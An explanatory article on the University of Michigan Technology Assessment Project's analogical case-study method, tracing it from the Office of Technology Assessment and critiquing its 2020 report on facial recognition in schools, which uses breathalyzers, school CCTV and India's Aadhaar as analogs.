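# Molly Kleinman and the University of Michigan's Analogical Case-Study Method of Technology Assessment

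## Where the method came from: the Office of Technology Assessment and its successors

Analogical case study (ACS) is a way of anticipating how a new technology will affect society by studying what happened with similar older technologies. Researchers at the University of Michigan used it in 2020 to ask what facial recognition would do in schools. Facial recognition was new there, but schools had used closed-circuit television (CCTV) for years, and the researchers treated the history of those cameras as evidence about the newer system. Users of the method call school CCTV an "analog" of facial recognition.

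The researchers belong to the Technology Assessment Project (TAP), part of the Science, Technology, and Public Policy program (STPP) at Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy. According to STPP's *Technology Assessment Project* page, TAP followed the facial recognition report with studies of vaccine hesitancy (2021), large language models (2022) and, most recently, advanced nuclear reactors. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from very large collections of text to predict and generate language. The Ford School's *Kumar Garg* event transcript identifies Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, as STPP's director. She is the project's most visible public representative.

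Molly Kleinman co-authored the facial recognition, language model and reactor reports. STPP's *Molly Kleinman* page lists her as managing director, in charge of daily management and strategic direction, and an August 2025 notice, STPP's *Kleinman gives keynote on AI regulation at Michigan civil rights forum* (2025), uses the same title. She trained in information science and higher education policy, after a first degree in English and gender studies. The Ford School's *The Last Word* (2023) says she earned a master's in information in 2007, was special assistant to Michigan's dean of libraries from 2009 to 2011, and completed a doctorate in 2018, the year she joined STPP. She became managing director in 2021.

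Kleinman and three colleagues organized a conference panel on the analogical case-study (ACS) method in July 2024. Parthasarathy, Djokic and colleagues trace ACS to a proposal by two American policy scholars, Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*. That proposal responded to the 1995 closing of the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional agency.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

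Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, with the aim of informing decisions about it. In the United States the practice acquired its own agency through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, Public Law 92-484. (Anyone who looks the Act up from Guston and Sarewitz will go astray, since they misprint the number as 94-484.)

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) partly out of rivalry with the executive branch. In the 1960s, the experts who advised Congress on new technologies came largely from the executive branch, and *I Want My OTA* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) notes that these same people would spend the money. In the 1972 House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The Act established OTA as a small agency within the legislative branch. Its main job was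 to give Congress "early indications" of the likely good and bad effects of using a technology. The Act also required it to compare different technical means to the same end and to point out where the evidence was too thin to support an estimate.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes how the office worked. A study began with a request from the chair of any congressional committee, from OTA's governing board, or from OTA's director after consulting the board. Six senators and six representatives sat on the board, half from each party, with the director as a nonvoting member. Ten outside experts sat on a separate advisory council with the heads of Congress's audit and research agencies. OTA's staff then defined the study, collected information, gathered expert opinion, hired contractors where they lacked the knowledge, and put the result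 through peer review. Most studies took 18 months to two years. The committee received an analysis of the issue and the options open to it. Peter Blair, who wrote a history of the office, says its assessments informed debate "without recommending specific policy actions".

OTA was cheap by Washington standards. Its appropriation rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Advocates sometimes quote a higher peak. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) puts it at $35 million in 1992, but that figure is correct only in 2019 dollars. Congress capped the staff at 143 employees for the office's last decade. Over its lifetime OTA produced about 750 documents, including background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

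In 1995 a new Republican majority, intent on shrinking the government, cut OTA's budget to what an orderly closure required. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, praised OTA's "invaluable service" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. Critics had long complained that the studies often arrived after the vote they were meant to inform. Some conservatives also thought the studies were biased, especially those on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls but accused part of its staff of setting out to discredit the missile shield. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, wrote just after the closure that the office was small and "got lost in the dust", but in 2025 he told Duffany that its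 very visible work on missile defense had got it into trouble.

The duplication argument looks weak in hindsight. One of the agencies Packard had in mind was the General Accounting Office (GAO). Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, pointed out at the time that GAO relied on OTA for the scientific parts of its own studies, and that 58 percent of OTA's staff held doctorates, compared with 4 percent of GAO's. Within seven years, Congress was telling GAO to learn technology assessment.

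### What does OTA's work now

That agency, since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), audits federal programs for Congress. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and in 2019 it set up a dedicated team, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), testimony by GAO's acting head to a Senate subcommittee, lists 44 assessments since 2019, including those still in progress. Several concern generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

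Like OTA, GAO avoids making recommendations in its technology assessments and offers "policy options" instead. Its auditors, by contrast, regularly make recommendations, including 1,833 new ones in fiscal year 2025. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on November 20, 2026, is a typical assessment. It describes how AI strengthens both attackers and defenders, then suggests options such as more environments for testing AI tools.

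GAO's chief scientist told Duffany that the team can meet "almost any" scientific or technical need Congress has. The team's resources are less certain. A 2025 House bill would have cut GAO's budget by about half. It did not become law, but GAO's appropriation has not changed since fiscal year 2024, and the 2027 request would leave the agency with a tenth fewer staff than it had at the end of fiscal year 2024. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency still plans to recruit AI experts under its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032.

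Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could in principle reopen OTA just by funding it. The House voted $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final appropriations act did not include the money. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has sponsored a series of bills to revive the office in modernized form. The first drew 51 co-sponsors, the second 31 and the third 11.

AI has renewed interest in restoring OTA. Tudor (2026) argued for it in early October in *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad*, and on October 29 Takano and four colleagues introduced H.R. 10946, which would rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. The sponsors include one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, according to U.S. Representative Don Beyer's announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Will (2026) reports in *Another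 bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the bill would have the office answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO to avoid duplication. The deadline addresses the old complaint about slowness, although a two-week answer is very different from an assessment that took two years. The bill specifies no funding amount. It was introduced with about two months left on the congressional calendar and lapses if the present Congress ends without passing it.

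### Other models

European parliaments were setting up technology assessment offices while the United States was closing OTA. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, Sclove (2010) counted a dozen of them. Guston and Sarewitz describe these offices as partly OTA's intellectual offspring, with the advantage of having started later. Some rely on experts, as OTA did, while others involve the public.

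In the 1980s and 1990s, Dutch researchers developed constructive technology assessment, which tries to change a technology while it is still being designed. OTA, by contrast, had advised legislators on how to respond to technologies that others were developing. Practitioners of the Dutch approach map an innovation's stakeholders alongside its technical development, run early small-scale experiments to catch unforeseen effects, and bring developers into discussion with the public. Social concerns then become design criteria, like cost or weight, before the technology is too deeply embedded to change.

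Participatory technology assessment gives ordinary citizens part of the work. Its best-known form is the Danish consensus conference, in which a panel of laypeople questions experts and writes up its own conclusions. Sclove, who organized the first American adaptation in 1997, argues that laypeople are better than experts at voicing ethical concerns and that they contribute experience that expert analysis leaves out. A panel also takes 2 to 12 months, which is faster than a typical OTA study. He criticizes OTA for never developing a way to hear informed citizens, for treating social and ethical effects unevenly, and for obscuring the value judgments that go into framing any study with its neutral manner. He would still keep experts, since a citizen panel needs expert analysis to work from.

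Guston and Sarewitz drew on all of this for real-time technology assessment. They wanted social scientists to work alongside natural scientists and engineers from the beginning of a research program, and they used nanotechnology, then a new federal priority, as their example. The scheme has four components, which are meant to run at the same time and feed one another:

1. Analogical case studies look at how society responded to earlier innovations: who responded, in what way and through which channels.
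2. Research program mapping tracks who is doing what in the field, from a single laboratory up to the international level.
3. Communication and early warning follows media coverage and public attitudes as they change, so that a conflict comes to light before positions harden.
4. Technology assessment and choice combines expert forecasting with public deliberation over scenarios, then checks whether the exercise changed what the researchers did.

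TAP's method comes from the first component. Guston and Sarewitz illustrate it with artificial cells, which might one day deliver drugs or clean up pollution. An analyst could treat such cells as the latest step in a line of medical implants that runs through prosthetics, organ transplants and artificial organs. The analyst could also treat them as hybrids of the natural and the artificial and compare them to genetically modified organisms, which the public received differently in medicine and in agriculture. The two comparisons draw attention to different worries, and Guston and Sarewitz say the value of the exercise depends on finding appropriate cases.

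They also warn that "one cannot make simple extrapolations from retrospective cases", because each case has its own context and accidents. Past cases can supply hypotheses and a list of things to watch for that researchers might otherwise miss. The warning reflects a general view that the course of a technology is largely unpredictable, but that society can still prepare for it. They observe that nobody can forecast an individual hurricane far in advance, yet building codes and evacuation plans still reduce the damage.

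TAP has made case studies, one of four components in the original design, into a freestanding method. In that design, the case studies yield hypotheses, which the other three components test against current research and opinion. A study that consists mainly of case histories has to test its hypotheses some other way or wait to see whether events confirm them. TAP's researchers also claim more for case studies than Guston and Sarewitz did. In the 2024 panel, Parthasarathy and colleagues report that TAP was "able to accurately predict many of the impacts" of the technologies it studied, but this is the group's judgment of its own work.

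### How TAP compares

| | OTA | Constructive | Participatory | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Congressional committees, OTA's board or its director | In the Netherlands, chiefly a national assessment office | Parliamentary agencies in Europe; universities and nonprofits in the US | TAP itself, sometimes with grant money |
| Who takes part | Staff, contractors, outside experts | Developers, users, other interested parties | Lay citizens, with experts to inform them | Academic researchers and students |
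| What evidence it uses | Technical and policy analysis, expert opinion | Maps of people and technical trends, early experiments, dialogue | Expert briefings, citizens' values and experience | Histories of comparable technologies |
| When it happens | When Congress faces a decision | During design | At any stage, often early | While the technology is emerging |
| Whether it recommends a policy | No, it sets out options | Its main product is a change in the design | The panel gives its own judgment | Yes |

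The last row shows the sharpest difference between OTA and TAP. OTA left the choice to Congress. TAP's 2020 report says that schools should not use facial recognition at all, and according to Parthasarathy and colleagues, every TAP report up to 2024 included recommendations for policymakers and technology developers. The difference is smaller in practice, because readers found verdicts in OTA's studies whether or not OTA had written any, as the quarrel over missile defense shows. If Sclove is right that every assessment rests on value judgments, an open recommendation at least lets readers see where a report's authors stand.

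TAP can be so direct because it has no legislature as its client. It can take up a subject before any politician has asked about it, whereas Guston and Sarewitz complained that parliamentary offices regularly needed a political trigger. Congress cannot abolish it for an unwelcome finding, although it depends on a university and on grants, including one from Michigan's Graham Sustainability Institute that supported the reactor study. It can also write for whoever makes the decision, which for cameras in classrooms is usually a state or a school district. Kleinman's keynote in July 2025, on AI in state and local government, was to an audience that OTA was not set up to serve.

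The drawback is that nobody in power has to read TAP's reports. A committee chair who had requested an OTA study had some reason to read it, while TAP must package and publicize its findings and hope that they spread. OTA could also require executive agencies to hand over information, a power no university group has. Grassley could vouch for OTA's procedures to fellow Republicans because he and other Republicans helped oversee them through its board. TAP has no such sponsors, so a legislator who dislikes a recommendation can dismiss it as the opinion of some professors. Jon Peha, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has written on science advice for Congress, argued in 2006 that members must suspect any outside report of "an undisclosed agenda".

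Relying on researchers instead of a citizen panel has different trade-offs. Guston and Sarewitz foresaw that the public might have little to say about a technology still in the laboratory, because the stakes would seem too abstract. Historical research avoids this problem because school cameras and nuclear plants have long records, which a small team can study without recruiting anyone. The work also trains students, who do most of TAP's case research and writing.

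A citizen panel would add people with no stake in the method. TAP's reports discuss at length the groups that technologies tend to harm, such as students who do not conform or communities with good reason to distrust medical institutions. Members of those groups appear in the histories, but the researchers decide which histories to tell and which harms count as similar. The panel could dispute those choices before publication. Under TAP's arrangement, that job falls to the team itself and, after publication, to the report's critics.

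## How an analogical case study is made

The most important decision in an analogical case study is which histories to tell. TAP's researchers make it over several rounds of work. *What's in the Chatterbox?* (Okerlund, Klasky and colleagues, 2022), the language model report, describes the procedure most fully. *The Reactor Around the Corner* (Lewis, Sibley and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked in the study of nuclear reactors and credits Parthasarathy with conceiving the method.

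### From reading list to recommendations

A study starts with training the research team. Okerlund and colleagues began theirs in May 2021 by training faculty, staff, students and a postdoctoral fellow in the method and in the history and sociology of technology. They published eleven months later, faster than most OTA studies. Much of the training draws on science and technology studies (STS), the study of how society and technology shape each other. The reactor team also read about how different governments have developed and regulated nuclear power.

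The team also reads speculative fiction to think more freely about what a technology might become, but doesn't treat it as evidence. The language model group chose N. K. Jemisin, and the reactor group chose Ted Chiang and Kim Stanley Robinson.

Then the researchers review what people already say about the technology. In 2021 little had been written about the social effects of language models, nearly all of it by journalists and researchers in the field. There was a great deal of material on reactors, and the team reviewed government and industry reports, laws, opinion pieces and documentaries. From the review, the team learns how the technology works and who is behind it. The team also lists the effects that people already expect and uses the list to choose its analogs.

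Researchers begin by brainstorming analogs. Type 1 cases resemble the new technology in function, while Type 2 cases resemble it in its expected social effects. An analog can belong to both types. *Cameras in the Classroom*, the 2020 report on facial recognition by Galligan, Rosenfeld and colleagues, uses CCTV as a Type 1 case and biobanks, which store tissue and DNA samples for research, as a Type 2 case. Like facial recognition, biobanks raise questions about consent and about who owns data from people's bodies. TAP defines technology broadly enough to include police officers stationed in schools.

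A researcher, usually a student, then looks for published histories of each case, sometimes adding primary sources, newspaper archives or informal interviews. The student writes up the case and presents it to the group. One talk at the July 2024 conference panel covered this stage. Kleinman probably gave it, since the panel had four organizers and four talks, and the other three talks fit her colleagues. According to the abstract that Parthasarathy and colleagues included in the program, students look for "patterns and trailheads", meaning features that recur across cases and clues that point to further cases. Supervisors encourage them to make arguments that nobody has made before. Newcomers may well notice things that specialists have stopped seeing. But they are also summarizing subjects that are new to them, mostly from other people's research, so someone has to check their work closely.

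Researchers follow these leads in another round of research. In the reactor study, early work on lithium mining, vaccines and Borlaug wheat (a crop developed to relieve hunger) suggested that technologies often play a part in international relations, so the team looked at Nord Stream 2, the gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. The rounds continue until they produce nothing new. Okerlund and colleagues continued until they were "confident" that they had exhausted the implications they could anticipate.

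Finally, the team sorts its findings into a handful of implications, TAP's word for broad social effects. Eleven analogs yielded five implications for facial recognition, dozens yielded six for language models, and about 40 yielded five for reactors. The team then writes recommendations, drawing on remedies that worked in some of the histories. The 2020 report has 15 recommendations, divided among national governments, states and schools, along with questions for parents to ask their school district.

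### The breathalyzer as evidence about school cameras

Galligan and colleagues added the breathalyzer while researching their first analogs, because it had raised so many concerns about accuracy. Although a machine that estimates blood alcohol from a driver's breath has little in common with a camera in a school corridor, both turn a measurement of someone's body into a finding that officials act on. In the United States, a failed breath test can lead to a fine, jail or the loss of a driver's license.

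The machines need skilled operators. The Canadian Society of Forensic Science recommends at least 20 hours of instruction, 31 hours of practice and 3 hours of examination before an officer tests drivers in the field, plus a refresher of at least 7 hours for anyone who has not used a machine in a year. It also recommends a full-time coordinator in any department with more than ten machines. Galligan and colleagues say few departments meet these standards, and they expect underfunded and understaffed schools to struggle in the same way.

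The machines also need calibration, which means checking their readings against a known standard and correcting them. Reason's *This Chronicle of Sloppy Alcohol Breath Testing Highlights the Hidden Problems* quotes a 2019 New York Times investigation, which found that judges in Massachusetts and New Jersey had thrown out more than 30,000 breath tests in 12 months, largely because of human error and lax oversight. Galligan and colleagues cite the same investigation but wrongly name the states as New York and New Jersey.

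They also blame police departments for the poor upkeep, though much of the fault lay at the state level. In New Jersey, the coordinator of the state police's alcohol testing unit faced an indictment in 2016 for failing to calibrate machines properly. JURIST's *New Jersey Supreme Court finds breathalyzer inadmissible in 20,000 drunk driving cases* (2018) puts the number of affected cases at 20,667. In Massachusetts, the state's highest court ruled in 2023 on the cases of about 27,000 people who had pleaded guilty to drunk driving between 2011 and 2019. According to *Mass. High Court Tosses About 30,000 Drunk Driving Cases* (2023), a state police laboratory unit had intentionally withheld evidence that would have helped defendants. TAP's 2020 report recommends that states set up technology offices to oversee training in schools, and the breathalyzer's history suggests that those offices would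 need oversight too.

Regulation of the devices is thin. The Food and Drug Administration exempts them, and Galligan and colleagues add that police can use them without any formal testing or independent verification. Their account omits a federal program. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued standards in 1973, according to its *Highway Safety Programs; Model Specifications for Devices To Measure Breath Alcohol* (2006), and its *Model Specifications* page lists devices that have passed its tests. But passing does not guarantee much about a particular machine years later. State rules vary too. Vermont evaluated one device and found it flawed, but Mississippi uses it. Manufacturers treat their software as a trade secret. When courts in New Jersey and Washington opened the code of two devices to examination, examiners found errors that could cause false results.

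With so little regulation, judges end up deciding whether a device is accurate. Federal courts and most state courts apply the Daubert standard, which lists five factors, such as a method's error rate, but sets no minimum for any of them. Lawyers can therefore argue about the same technology again in each case, and defendants with good lawyers and experts do better. Galligan and colleagues expect a similar divide in schools between students whose parents have the time and means to challenge a false match and those whose parents do not.

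They illustrate the point about courts mainly with fingerprints, but the breathalyzer would have been a better example. Silvia (2023), in *Breath Test Litigation Update*, counts three decisions by Massachusetts's highest court over most of two decades. The 27,000 defendants had pleaded guilty, so no trial had tested the evidence against them. To undo a plea, they must still show that they would not have entered it if they had known about the misconduct.

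From this history the team inferred that a lack of regulation could lead to errors in how schools calibrate facial recognition and interpret its results. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A breathalyzer gives reliable results only if trained people maintain it, calibrate it and interpret its readings.
2. In the United States, training and oversight were often poor, and courts threw out tens of thousands of results.
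3. Facial recognition also depends on upkeep and human judgment, and schools would use it with little training and almost no regulation.
4. Poor upkeep and weak oversight caused the breathalyzer's failures, and they would have the same effect on facial recognition in schools.
5. Therefore, facial recognition in schools is likely to produce errors that nobody catches.

Without step 4, the argument shows only that two technologies are similar, and similar technologies can fail for different reasons.

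Some of the evidence for step 4 comes from facial recognition itself rather than from the breathalyzer. Facial recognition software scores how alike two faces are, and someone has to set the score that counts as a match. If it is too low, the system flags the wrong people, and if it is too high, the system misses the right ones. Upkeep can also lapse. In 2020, Pinellas County, Florida, was still using a system last updated in 2014.

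However, a state laboratory that hides evidence is a different problem from a busy school that falls behind on updates. A technician can also check a breathalyzer against a sample of known alcohol content, but schools have no test that simple for a system that must recognize growing children. This makes the outlook for schools worse, as does the absence of a court, because a wrongly flagged student may only ever face the principal, while a drunk-driving charge gives a defense lawyer the chance to uncover a bad machine.

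The breathalyzer case gives schools good reason to expect upkeep to fail unless someone pays for it and checks it. The case does not show how often errors would occur, and it is not enough to support the 2020 report's stronger claim that poor maintenance would make the results "not only meaningless, but dangerous".

### Objections and replies

Shared causes are a problem for every analog, but Type 2 cases also invite circular reasoning. Okerlund and colleagues expected language models to be racially biased, so they studied medical devices with a record of racial bias. The bias of those devices is not evidence that language models will be biased too, but their history can add detail about how bias gets into a technology, who notices it and what corrects it.

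TAP's best defense of the method is that repeated rounds of research turn up effects nobody had listed at the start. For example, Galligan and colleagues followed up only in their second phase on how police officers and metal detectors in schools, both meant to keep students safe, often made racism worse. That was a real discovery, but once a team has made one, it looks for more cases that match.

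Harmful cases may also displace benign ones. All five implications for facial recognition are bad, as are all five for reactors. TAP does study successes, but mainly as a source of remedies. To show that weak oversight causes errors, a researcher would want to compare places with weak and strong oversight. The 2020 report begins such a comparison with Vermont and Mississippi but does not pursue it.

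The stopping rule depends on who is on the team. A team of engineers or a team of parents might run out of ideas at a different point and end up with a different list of implications. Outsiders can't tell whether a team stopped because it could find no more implications or because the semester ended.

The reports do not attach probabilities or dates to their forecasts, and the certainty of their wording varies. Within one chapter, Lewis and colleagues write that small reactors "will" worsen imbalances of power between countries, that they are "likely" to become tools of competition and that powerful states "could" use them for geopolitical ends. Anyone checking the forecast in 2035 will have to choose which version to test.

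TAP bases its general defense of the method on STS research, which has found that societies deal with new technologies in recurring ways. In the private and competitive American health care market, for example, medical innovation tends to favor technical novelty over usefulness in diagnosis and treatment. An analyst who knows that pattern can say something about the next device before it is built. Lewis and colleagues write that the patterns stay relatively stable over time and "within a national context", but their own cases range from Dutch water boards to Nantucket whalers on the eve of the American Revolution. Galligan and colleagues likewise use British school cameras in a report written largely with American schools in mind. Such comparisons need a further argument that the pattern holds across borders.

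Another defense is to treat the case studies as a source of hypotheses, as Guston and Sarewitz intended. None of these objections is then fatal, because a hypothesis can come from a lopsided sample as long as somebody tests it afterward. Okerlund and colleagues do write "we hypothesize", but their hypothesis is about the method itself, that knowing how societies managed past technologies makes it possible to anticipate how they will manage new ones. They present their findings about language models as conclusions.

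In *Using historical cases to shape public and policy discussion about emerging technologies*, Parthasarathy (2024) gives her impression that the "meta-analysis" and the lack of quantitative data puzzled some readers, though most appreciated the analysis and recommendations. The puzzlement is understandable because a meta-analysis in medicine usually pools numerical results from studies that meet criteria set in advance, whereas TAP combines histories and chooses many of them as it goes along.

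### Vaccines and reactors

TAP's 2021 study of hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines extended the method from studying a technology to studying the public's response to one. In another abstract from the 2024 panel, someone who took part as a doctoral student says the project taught them to connect a technology's past with its present and future, and to work with people from other disciplines.

The 2025 report is about small modular reactors, which generate up to 300 megawatts, about a third of the output of a large conventional reactor. Developers hope to make the parts in factories and assemble them on site. STPP worked with Michigan's nuclear engineering department, and Denia Djokić, who co-wrote the report, is a nuclear engineer. Two outside specialists, Madicken Munk of Oregon State University and Benjamin Schmitt of the University of Pennsylvania, also gave feedback.

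The team broadened Type 1 to include technologies that people developed in response to a perceived crisis, as they are now developing small reactors in response to climate change. This allowed the team to include wheat and vaccines. Chernobyl and Fukushima were the obvious Type 2 cases, but others had covered them thoroughly, and the researchers wanted to see what the wider history of technology could add. They began instead with cases like the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner that suffered catastrophic crashes. They concluded that the aviation industry had regulated itself and gained influence over its official regulators, and so had put profit ahead of attention to the risks of a new system.

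Most debate about small reactors concerns cost, safety, waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Lewis and colleagues' findings are broader. They expect markets to take priority over the public good and local and Indigenous knowledge to be overlooked. They also expect the reactors to entrench inequalities between countries, worsen environmental injustice and fail to bring the promised local development. They argue that former coal workers will struggle to get the promised jobs because the work requires expertise that most rural communities lack.

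Lewis and colleagues use Nord Stream 2 as one of their main cases for the finding about inequalities between countries. The pipeline gave Russia a way to sell gas to Europe without sending it through Ukraine. Soon after its completion in 2021, Russia threatened to end gas transport through Ukraine unless Ukraine stopped its military activity in the Donbas region. The researchers expect countries that export reactors to gain similar leverage over their customers.

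The causes of dependence only partly apply to small reactors. A gas supplier has power because it can close a valve. The report says many small reactors will run for at least three years without refueling, and some for decades, so a threat to cut off fuel would take much longer to have an effect. Dependence could arise in other ways. When the report appeared, Russia was the only commercial producer of the more highly enriched uranium that many of the designs need, and its state nuclear company, Rosatom, was due to build, finance and operate a nuclear plant in Turkey. These examples support the finding better than the pipeline does, and they come from the nuclear industry, where the team had chosen not to begin.

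## Facial recognition in schools: the 2020 report and what followed

Galligan and colleagues chose to study schools in *Cameras in the Classroom* because few had facial recognition yet and because students are especially vulnerable. At the report's launch webinar in September 2020, Parthasarathy also pointed to a district near Niagara Falls that had announced a system in 2018. She introduced Kleinman as the team's expert in educational technology.

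Facial recognition software converts measurements of a face in an image into numbers and compares them with those of stored faces. Some systems check a face against a single record, as a phone does to unlock for its owner, while others search a whole database. Schools can use the software to take attendance, charge for lunch or watch the doors for people on a list.

Facial recognition took schools little effort to adopt. In the 2015–16 school year, 81 percent of American public schools had security cameras, and Coyle and Richardson (2023) observe in *Bottom-Up Biometric Regulation* that districts can often add facial recognition to cameras they already own. One vendor, RealNetworks, offered its software to schools for free.

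### Eleven analogs and five implications

| Implication | What the team expected | Main analogs |
|---|---|---|
| Exacerbating racism | Staff and software single out students of color | Police in schools, stop and frisk, airport security, metal detectors |
| Normalizing surveillance | Schools find new uses for the system, and students get used to constant watching | School CCTV, fingerprinting, India's Aadhaar identity system |
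| Defining the acceptable student | Schools punish or exclude students who look or behave differently | School CCTV, predictive policing, Aadhaar |
| Commodifying data | Companies profit from students' data without real consent | Predictive policing, biobanks, *Moore v. Regents* |
| Institutionalizing inaccuracy | Schools come to depend on systems whose errors few people can check | Predictive policing, school CCTV, fingerprinting, breathalyzers |

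Predictive policing uses past crime data to forecast where crime will happen. In *Moore*, a 1990 case, California's highest court ruled that a patient did not own the cells from which his doctor had developed a profitable cell line.

The analogs for racism mostly concern bias among the people in charge. In the late 1990s, Black and Latino residents made up 49.3 percent of New York City's population but accounted for 83.6 percent of stops under stop and frisk, which let police stop and search anyone they found suspicious. Those stops led to arrests less often than stops of white residents, which suggests that officers had weaker grounds for them. Galligan and colleagues expected school administrators to use facial recognition to target students of color in the same way, regardless of any bias in the software.

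### CCTV in British schools

By 2011, about 85 percent of secondary schools in the United Kingdom had CCTV. Schools had installed the cameras for security, but staff went on to use the footage to catch truants, smokers and bullies. Galligan and colleagues base their account mainly on the work of the criminologist Emmeline Taylor, which included interviews with pupils. Pupils said that whoever watched the screens judged people by their clothes and might see someone in a hooded top as a troublemaker. Many resented the cameras but felt powerless to change anything.

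Birnhack and colleagues later interviewed children in primary schools and found that they accepted cameras for security but not for monitoring their behavior. Many were unsure when they were being watched, because the schools had not clearly explained how the system worked.

TAP calls this shift from catching intruders to policing pupils "mission creep". The analogy with facial recognition is close here because the same staff would control both systems, often through the same cameras. A principal who already has the recordings can use them for a second purpose with almost no extra effort. Facial recognition would make this even easier, because software can find every appearance of one student without anyone having to watch the footage.

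The interviews are good evidence that mission creep happens and that pupils dislike it. It is hard to judge from them how often it happens, because Galligan and colleagues do not say how many pupils or schools either researcher studied. At the webinar, Galligan nevertheless predicted that administrators would be "unable to resist the temptation" to use facial recognition for other purposes.

The CCTV analogy fits less well for a system like Lockport's, in a district near Niagara Falls. According to Education Week (2023), Lockport meant to look for adults, such as people on a sex offender list, and to leave students out of the database. A CCTV camera records everyone, so staff can use it to watch students without changing anything. To identify students, Lockport's staff would first have had to add their faces to the database, which a rule can forbid and an auditor can detect.

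Galligan and colleagues also argue that CCTV rarely prevents crime. They cite a British government analysis of 14 CCTV projects, only two of which significantly reduced crime. Both were in parking lots, and the crime moved elsewhere. In schools, they say, nobody watches the screens all the time, so nobody can step in until it is too late. The CCTV finding transfers less well to facial recognition, which is meant to solve that problem by sending an alert.

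But the system issues alerts only for people on a list. According to a state review quoted by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), staff need "some type of forewarning" that a person should not enter. A student who has never threatened anyone but arrives with a gun will not be on the list.

### Aadhaar and the people it could not read

Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, is the largest in the world. India launched it in 2009 and had enrolled about 1.2 billion people by 2018. The system records each person's fingerprints, irises and face and assigns them a 12-digit number, which Indians came to need for welfare, pensions, mobile phones and much else.

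Many manual laborers and leprosy patients could not register because they had damaged fingerprints or eyes. The people the machines were most likely to reject were often those who most needed food rations. In the state of Jharkhand, 20 percent of households could not get their rations, more than five times the failure rate under the old system.

Galligan and colleagues expected a milder version of this in schools, with software marking students absent or preventing them from paying for lunch. This would happen because children's faces change as they grow, much as manual work damages fingerprints. The team considered a photo on file unreliable after a year.

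The stakes are much lower in a school cafeteria, though, where a worker who knows a child can wave her through. A family without rations may go hungry. The Jharkhand figure also calls for caution, because Galligan and colleagues do not separate unreadable fingerprints from other possible causes, such as faulty equipment.

Aadhaar also illustrates only false negatives, which harm people by failing to recognize them. In a watchlist system like Lockport's, a false negative lets a barred person walk in unnoticed. Innocent people are harmed by false positives, when the software mistakes them for someone on the list. Aadhaar is therefore a good analog for lunch lines and attendance but a poor one for most watchlists. The exception is a system that treats every unfamiliar face as an intruder's, because failing to recognize a student could send a security guard after them.

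The comparison is stronger for data security. In 2017, reporters from an Indian newspaper paid the equivalent of eight dollars for access to Aadhaar users' names and contact details, and 210 government websites exposed personal data. A school district has far fewer records to lose, but it also has less money and expertise to protect them, and students cannot replace stolen facial data as they would a password.

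### Would better software help?

TAP based part of its case on error rates. Galligan and colleagues cited a 2019 study in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tested 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers. The algorithms misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Depending on the software, they also produced two to five times as many false positives for women as for men.

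These figures are now out of date, and "up to 100 times" was the top of a range even then. Another of the report's sources, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested whether software could tell a person's gender. A program that does this badly may still be good at matching faces.

Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group, told Foss (2023) that unequal error rates were "mostly a solved problem" in the newest products (*Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings*). Parker has an interest in saying so, and schools do not always have the newest products. To check his claim, a district would need error rates for children from the exact software it planned to buy. In 2020, most of the faces in the databases were of people between 20 and 60.

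Galligan and colleagues responded to the promise of better software by writing that perfect accuracy could make facial recognition in schools "even more damaging". This seems to make their forecast of harm impossible to refute, since both good and bad software would confirm it.

But the claim describes two separate mechanisms. Inaccurate software harms students by misidentifying them or failing to recognize them, while accurate software harms them by making them easy to track and punish. Better accuracy should reduce the first harm and may increase the second. A researcher could check for the first by counting errors and the students affected, and for the second by logging what staff searched for.

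TAP predicts that the software will misidentify students of color more often and that administrators will watch them more closely. The forecast becomes impossible to refute only if its defenders switch between these two predictions. If the error gaps have closed, TAP should give up the first prediction but could keep the second. If a ban is right even for perfect software, the argument for it has to rest on cases like CCTV, and the NIST figures add little.

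### What TAP recommended

Galligan and colleagues proposed that governments unwilling to ban facial recognition in schools impose a national moratorium while an advisory committee worked out regulations. They thought this work would take five years.

The team also wrote rules for schools that used facial recognition anyway. These schools should use an alternative if one exists, and should not use facial recognition to police students' behavior. They should delete student data at the end of each school year and employ at least one person per school to manage the system. In practice, the staffing rule comes close to a ban, because the team itself describes schools as underfunded and understaffed.

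Schools should also run a pilot, set the criteria for success beforehand, and sign a first contract that lasts no longer than the pilot. This is the most useful rule for testing TAP's forecasts, because a school that followed it would have to count false matches, study the effects on students and find out whether crime had simply moved off campus.

### How New York came to ban it

Lockport paid for its system with money from a state bond that voters had approved in 2014 for school technology. In 2016 the district proposed spending $3,810,833 on cameras, servers and software to recognize faces and objects. It held the required public hearing in the middle of the summer break, and nobody commented.

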